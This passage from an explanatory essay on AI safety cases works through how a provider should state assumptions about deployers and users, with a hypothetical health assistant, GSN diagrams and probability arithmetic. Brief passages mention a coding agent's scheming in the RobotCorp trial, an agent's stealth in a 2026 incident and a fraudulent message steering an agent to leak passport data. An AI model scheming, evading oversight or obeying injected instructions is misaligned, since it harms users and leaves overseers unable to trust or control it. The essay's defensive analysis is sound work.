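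*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates the risk stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. The paper examines part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to be true. For 95% confidence in that part, each component needed 99.3% confidence, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. If the provider were 95% confident in each of the health assistant's eight assumptions, the doubts could add up to 40%.

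Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. The same paper cites interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and one positively. It also reports that the developers of the method it used attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using the numbers for comparisons. The risk formula deserves similar caution because it is better at showing which assumption matters most than at proving that a deployment is safe.

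### Compliance as a claim to justify

Clymer and colleagues say that a developer must justify the claim that deployers will comply with the terms of service before it considers how its AI systems could cause a catastrophe. This is better than assuming compliance, but the claim is true only if every deployer complies. If 100 deployers each had an independent 99.9% chance of complying, the chance that all of them would comply is 0.999^100, or about 90%.

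Clymer and colleagues also let developers attach probabilities to claims. When two claims must both be true, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

In the classifier example, the chance that the classifier is on and no harm occurs is 0.99999 × 0.95, or about 95%. Counting everything else as risk gives about 5,001 in 100,000 instead of 101, because it treats every session with the classifier off as harmful. That figure is right if nobody knows what happens after a breach. But it does not fall when the provider makes breaches less dangerous, which in this example is the easiest way to reach the target.

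Under their framework, auditors should keep investigating whether a safety case still holds and revoke its certification if it doesn't. But auditors can keep checking only some of the claims about deployers.

### Configuration assumptions can be premises

A premise is a statement that the rest of the argument may take as true. Checking 6,000 sessions is easy for a configuration assumption, since the cloud company could check the settings for all 10,000 questions the health assistant answers each day.

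To support a claim that an assumption is violated in at most 0.05% of sessions, the sampled sessions have to cover the whole period of the claim, because 6,000 sessions from Monday can't show whether the assumption held on Tuesday. If traffic is steady, the limit allows about 4.4 hours of violations a year. The Grok fault of July 2025 lasted 16 hours, which would have used up more than three years of permitted violation time. With one violation every ten months, somebody would have to check about every seven hours to stay within the limit. Checking every request and rejecting those that fail is simpler.

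A configuration premise that includes its checker, channel and date might read: "Since 1 December 2026, the cloud company has rejected every marketplace request with a temperature above 0.3." The premise should describe a mechanism, because a written policy alone doesn't prevent violations. In the RobotCorp trial, the coding agent was supposed to have no access to the safety case or the review process. Barrett and colleagues recorded an open doubt that a breach might go unnoticed, because only a policy prohibited access. For such restrictions, their draft case requires enforcement and a separate claim that the enforcement works.

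### User-population assumptions can be premises with a limit

Checking who typed a question is harder than checking a setting, but it is possible. The health company could ask randomly chosen users to repeat the face check in the middle of a conversation and count every refusal as a failure, though this would annoy people.

The assistant can also tolerate far more failures here. In the earlier example, answers to children were ten times as likely to be dangerous, not 2,000 times, so the claim held as long as children asked no more than about 2.8% of the questions. If they actually asked 2.1%, the company would need to check about 3,100 randomly chosen questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the share was below 2.8%.

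The safety case should use the premise "children ask at most 2.8% of questions" rather than "users are adults". Sign-up checks cover only the accounts' owners, so the case needs a separate argument about borrowed accounts, based for example on tests of the assistant with teenagers' questions.

If a safety case assumes that users are vetted security researchers, it needs a stricter argument for unchecked traffic, because attackers will look for access that isn't checked. The control arguments that Clymer and colleagues describe assume that some users follow the most harmful strategy open to them. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then lists these strategies and tries to show that the safeguards stop them. A provider should make the same worst-case assumption about every request that doesn't come from a vetted person, and in practice should send those requests to a version of the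 model that still refuses to write exploits.

### Input distribution and intent can't be premises

No sample can confirm an assumption about future inputs before launch. For intent, even a perfect record may be worthless. One measure of how much a piece of evidence E adds to a claim C, which Barrett, Fox and colleagues take from work on safety cases, is

weight = log(P(C | E) / P(C))

A health company's requests would look the same whether or not it used the answers to refuse people insurance. Six thousand ordinary requests therefore leave the probability that it is honest unchanged, so the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1 and the weight is zero. A signed declaration carries slightly more weight. If it raises that probability from 99.90% to 99.91%, its weight is about 0.0001, because the probability was already almost as high before the company signed.

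A provider can still write a safety case for such a deployment, in one of four ways.

The provider claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers are dangerously wrong. This rate is the same whether or not an insurer later reads the answers. The two harm figures in the formula are therefore equal, so the claim doesn't depend on assumption A or the chance that it fails. The insurance risk still exists, but it belongs in a different claim.

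**Replacing the assumption with an enforced or recorded condition.** *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes a travel agency's AI agent that arranges a family's trip and holds their passport details behind a checking program. The contract allows the passport details to go only to the designated consulate. When a fraudulent message tells the agent to send them elsewhere, the program blocks the request because the recipient isn't on the approved list. The program doesn't need to determine whether the agent was dishonest or deceived. This protection works because the details never leave the program's custody without a check. The health company, however, receives the assistant's answers and could copy them anywhere, so limits on access and exports give weaker protection.

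**Test how far the result moves.** The provider can calculate how often the assumption may fail before the claim becomes false:

break-even = (target − risk if A holds) / (risk if A fails − risk if A holds)

For questions about combining medicines, the earlier figures per 100,000 give a limit of (10 − 1) / (1,000 − 1), or about 0.9% of traffic. If every plausible forecast were below 0.5%, the provider could report the margin and the reasons for the forecasts. If one new hospital could push the share to 2%, the claim wouldn't hold. The method doesn't work for a class of questions that nobody has thought of, because the provider has no share to vary.

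The provider could narrow its claim to exclude questions about combining medicines. But people would still ask them, so the claim would be more accurate without making anyone safer. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether a case is coherent only because somebody narrowed the system's boundary. Their own RobotCorp case covered only scheming, which made up a quarter of its risk allowance of 1 in 10,000. It left harm from human malice (half the allowance) and from an agent's mistakes (the other quarter) to separate safety cases. The team conceded that, in a real project, leaving out misuse might be a sign that it had chosen the wrong risks to study.

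### How to show assumptions in the argument

Many safety cases use diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which rectangles are claims and circles refer to evidence. An oval marked "A" is an assumption, which the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC, 2021) defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath it.

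If the provider put "users are adults" in an oval under its main claim, the entire case would depend on a statement with no evidence. The oval marks the statement as an assumption, but a reader could easily take it for a minor note. The bounded version belongs in a rectangle, with the age-check results in a circle below it. If the provider plans to gather evidence but hasn't yet, GSN marks the claim as undeveloped with a hollow diamond. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, another standard for such diagrams, makes the same distinction by labelling a claim either "assumed" or "needsSupport". An assessor should ask for a date by which each "needsSupport" claim will have its evidence.

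Configuration premises should also be rectangles, with dated logs beneath them. An assumption about inputs or intent should appear as an oval only if the main claim mentions it, as in "the assistant is safe if the mix of questions stays within these limits". Otherwise the diagram makes a conditional claim look unconditional. SCSC adds that using the notation doesn't establish that an argument is true.

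Assurance 2.0, the method used in the RobotCorp trial, emphasizes doubts more. Its users build the argument for safety and then search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. Finally, they judge whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a finished case also records the defeaters that users have answered.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe three types of defeater, and all of them could apply to "users are adults":

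| Type | What it challenges | Example for the health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Support staff receive messages from schoolchildren |
| Undermining | The evidence | The age estimator's developer tested it only on well-lit photos |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | A face check at sign-up doesn't show who typed the question |

Assumptions often go unstated in the step from evidence to claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that Assurance 2.0 requires the writer to state them as side-claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a developer that claims it could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Adding up the times for the separate tasks supports this claim only if staff do one task after another without delay. Stating that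 condition as a side-claim lets a reviewer object that a delay between tasks could push the total past seven days.

### Conditions of use for trains and cars

Suppliers of railway and car parts often design a part before they know exactly where it will go. Barrett and colleagues' proposal for component safety cases draws partly on how these industries handle this. Under the railway standard EN 50129, a supplier's safety case comes with safety application conditions, which are rules for using the equipment safely. The car standard ISO 26262 has the "safety element out of context", a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind, using stated assumptions about the vehicle.

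In both industries, the supplier must show that the part is safe if the conditions hold. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a railway system or a car, must show that the conditions hold. Adler and Klaes add a third party for industrial robots. The supplier makes a claim about a component, the manufacturer about the intended use of the whole machine, and the operating company about how it uses the machine in practice.

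For the health assistant, the model provider is the supplier, and the health company is both manufacturer and operator. The cloud company has no obvious counterpart, although only it can read the temperature of every request. The safety case therefore has to assign the cloud company duties that a car-parts supplier would expect the carmaker to take on.

The comparison works best for settings. If a supplier states that a controller is safe up to 85°C, the carmaker can measure the temperature where the controller will sit, much as the cloud company can read the temperature field in a request. The comparison works less well for the mix of questions users ask. The health company knows its users better than the provider does, but neither can measure next year's questions, so making the health company responsible for that condition would give it a duty it can't fulfil.

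Car and aircraft makers have standards that set how much safety work each level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier AI had no such standard, which left developers to decide how much was enough. Without one, it is also hard for a deployer to know how thoroughly it must check a provider's conditions.

### The health assistant's completed list

| Assumption | Role in the case | What the case states | Who has to show it |
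|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model version answers every request | Premise | Every request gets an answer from that version or an error | Cloud company; health company for any traffic it sends elsewhere |
| Temperature is at most 0.3 | Premise | The service applies the setting and rejects higher or missing values | Cloud company |
| The system prompt contains the emergency-referral text | Premise | The full prompt matches the approved text, and users see the answers unaltered | Cloud company for the prompt; health company for the screen |
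| The safety classifier is on | Premise | No answer goes out while it is off; a separate entry covers how well it works | Cloud company |
| Users are adults | Premise with a limit | Children ask at most 2.8% of questions, including on borrowed accounts | Health company |
| Users do not rely on it for dosing | Replaced by a guarantee | The assistant never states a dose | Provider and health company, in tests before launch |
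| Questions resemble the test set | Not a premise | Questions about combining medicines stay below 0.9%, or the company restricts the assistant; staff read questions that fit no known class | Health company |
| The deployer does not use answers to refuse insurance | Not a premise | The claim covers only wrong answers; access limits and deletion reduce the separate insurance risk | Health company, with an outside auditor |

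Each limit in the table assumes that nothing else goes wrong, so the deployment can't reach all of them at once. The provider promised fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 10,000. When children ask 2.1% of the questions, the rate is already 0.95 in 10,000, which leaves about 0.05 for all other failures combined.

Suppose 200 in 10,000 answers were dangerous with the classifier off. The classifier could then be off for only about 0.025% of the time, or two hours a year, and only if every other assumption held throughout. Requiring an estimated age of at least 25 at sign-up would lower the children's share to 1.1% and allow the classifier to be off for about five hours a year. The lower age bar of 18 leaves almost no room for anything else to fail, though it looked sufficient when age was the only concern.

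The provider could also promise less, such as a limit of 2 dangerous answers in 10,000. The classifier could then be off for about 46 hours a year, so a fault as long as Grok's would not break the promise. Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe this as a choice between a strong claim that deserves less confidence and a weaker claim that deserves more. In this example the weaker promise is probably better, because having the classifier off for a single evening would break the stronger one.

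### Do stated conditions let providers shift the blame?

A long list of conditions may protect the provider more than it protects users. After an accident, the provider can look for a condition the deployer broke and say that its safety claim never applied. The deployer may be a small company without the staff to check forty conditions.

Requiring the provider to publish the total from the risk formula would remove part of this advantage. In the classifier example, the provider would report 101 in 100,000, not the 1 in 100,000 that applies when everyone follows the instructions. Adding a condition would improve the published figure only if it led to fewer failures or less harm.

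The machinery standard EN ISO 12100, which Adler and Klaes describe, requires manufacturers to deal with hazards in a fixed order. They must first design the hazard out, for instance by using a weaker engine. For what remains, they add technical protection, such as a light barrier that stops the machine when someone walks through it. Only then may they rely on information for the user, such as a warning sign.

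A provider that puts technical controls ahead of written instructions would stop the assistant from stating doses before telling users not to rely on it for dosing. It would also block requests with the wrong sampling temperature before writing a temperature limit into its terms. A clause in a usage policy works like a warning sign, so an assessor should ask what the provider tried first.

A condition shouldn't count in the provider's favour if it covers something the provider could have prevented or something the deployer can't check. But leaving conditions unstated wouldn't protect deployers, because the safety claim would still depend on those conditions and nobody would know whom to ask about them.

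### Would any general-purpose model still have a safety case?

Users can ask a general-purpose model almost anything, and deployers can use it for almost any purpose. If a safety case can't assume anything about the questions or the deployers, the provider apparently has to prove that the model is safe even with the worst of both. Barrett and colleagues doubt that the most capable models could still pass this test, citing the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent showed in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

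However, doing without such an assumption is only one of the four ways to handle it. An enforced condition also limits the harm possible in the worst case. A malicious customer can do less harm through an assistant that answers only health questions, has a fixed prompt and can't run code. The full worst case applies where nothing restricts the deployer, as with downloadable weights.

Safety engineers don't normally write a safety case that covers every possible use of a product. Feakins and colleagues quote a definition under which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also argues for assessing the whole system. The health assistant can therefore have a safety case even if no safety case covers every use of the model inside it.

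A provider with 100,000 deployers can't write a safety case for each one, but it could write a few for standard configurations, each with a fixed set of safeguards, and let deployers choose among them. Deployers that wanted a different configuration would have to write their own safety case, as RobotCorp began to do.

The objection is correct for some releases. If a model can write working exploits and anyone can use it with any settings, its provider may have no valid safety case under these rules. The provider can then restrict access or release the model without claiming to have shown that it is safe.
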